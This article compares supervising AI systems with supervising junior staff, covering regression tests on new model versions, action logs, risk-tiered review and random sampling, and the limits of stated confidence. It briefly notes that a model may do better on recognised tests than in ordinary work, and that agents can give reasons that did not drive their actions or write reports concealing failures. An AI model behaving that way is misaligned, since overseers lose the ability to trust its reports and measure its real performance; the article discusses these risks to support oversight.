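When a new version of the AI arrives, the firm can rerun old cases on it. Suppose reviewers have already checked 500 payments, and the new version drafts 490 of them exactly as before. People then need to read only the ten that differ, which costs $200 instead of $10,000. But if reviewers missed an error the first time and the new version repeats it, the comparison won't reveal it. A random set of 500 old payments is also unlikely to contain a severe error, so the firm should add every serious mistake it knows about, as well as invented cases such as a new recipient whose name resembles a regular supplier's. The firm can repeat these tests as often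 as it likes, which a junior would not tolerate, but a model that recognises them as tests may do better on them than in ordinary work.

Software can also log every step an AI system takes, including the documents it opens and the commands it runs. A supervisor usually has to take a junior's word that they compared the invoice with the contract, but an AI system's log can show whether it opened the contract at all. The log is better evidence than the system's own explanation because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents can give reasons that didn't drive their actions or write reports that conceal failures.

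### Which habits to keep

There is some evidence that experience managing people helps with directing AI. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user understood the task, using signs such as how precisely they gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that management skills may transfer, but adds that managers may simply be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted, which counts as verification. The model may also have rated users' expertise too generously when a session went well.

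Knowing the work, giving clear instructions and deciding what to verify are useful when supervising either AI or junior staff. Other habits need changing for AI or don't work at all.

| Habit | Does it transfer? | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over one kind of task at a time | Yes | Define each kind narrowly |
| Supervising more closely where a mistake would do more harm | Yes | Set coverage and review depth by risk tier |
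| Reviewing everything at first | With changes | Start again for new kinds of work and new models |
| Relaxing as a good record builds up | With changes | Keep a separate record for each task and model, and never stop sampling |
| Giving feedback | With changes | Turn it into a rule or an automated test, then check that it works |
| Asking how the work was done | With changes | Read the log before the explanation |
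| Reading for hesitation | Mostly not | Compare stated confidence with checked results |
| Trusting someone with easy work because they do hard work well | No | Test the easy work too |
| Making surprise checks to encourage care | No | Use random checks to measure the error rate |

A junior's early mistakes become rarer as the junior learns, so the manager can gradually check less. An AI system will make the same mistakes in its tenth week as in its first unless somebody changes something, so the purpose of full review at the start is to find recurring faults to fix. If reviewers check every payment in the first month, they have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the five errors from the misread template, compared with 14% if they check 5% of payments.

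Once the firm has fixed those faults and checked enough clean items, it can reduce its checks in steps like those for Taiwan's radiation technologists. Reviewers might first check every payment of a new kind, then only the irreversible ones, and later only those that a rule or a second system flags. They would also check a random sample at every step. People often reduce their checks without such steps, as many experienced Claude Code users do when they turn on automatic approval.

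Watching for hesitation is probably the hardest habit to give up when supervising AI. A junior who isn't sure about an invoice may ask a colleague, leave a note or take longer than usual. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, a guide for training medical physicists, treats knowing when to seek help and admitting mistakes as part of a trainee's trustworthiness. Kleijer and colleagues describe how experienced supervisors get a gut feeling when a trainee departs from the pattern they have come to expect from earlier trainees.

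An AI system may write just as fluently when it is wrong, and a supervisor's experience with trainees is a poor guide to the kinds of errors it makes. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A firm can ask the system how confident it is, but the answer is often a weak guide to which items are wrong, so high confidence is not a good reason to skip checking a payment that could cost $1 million.
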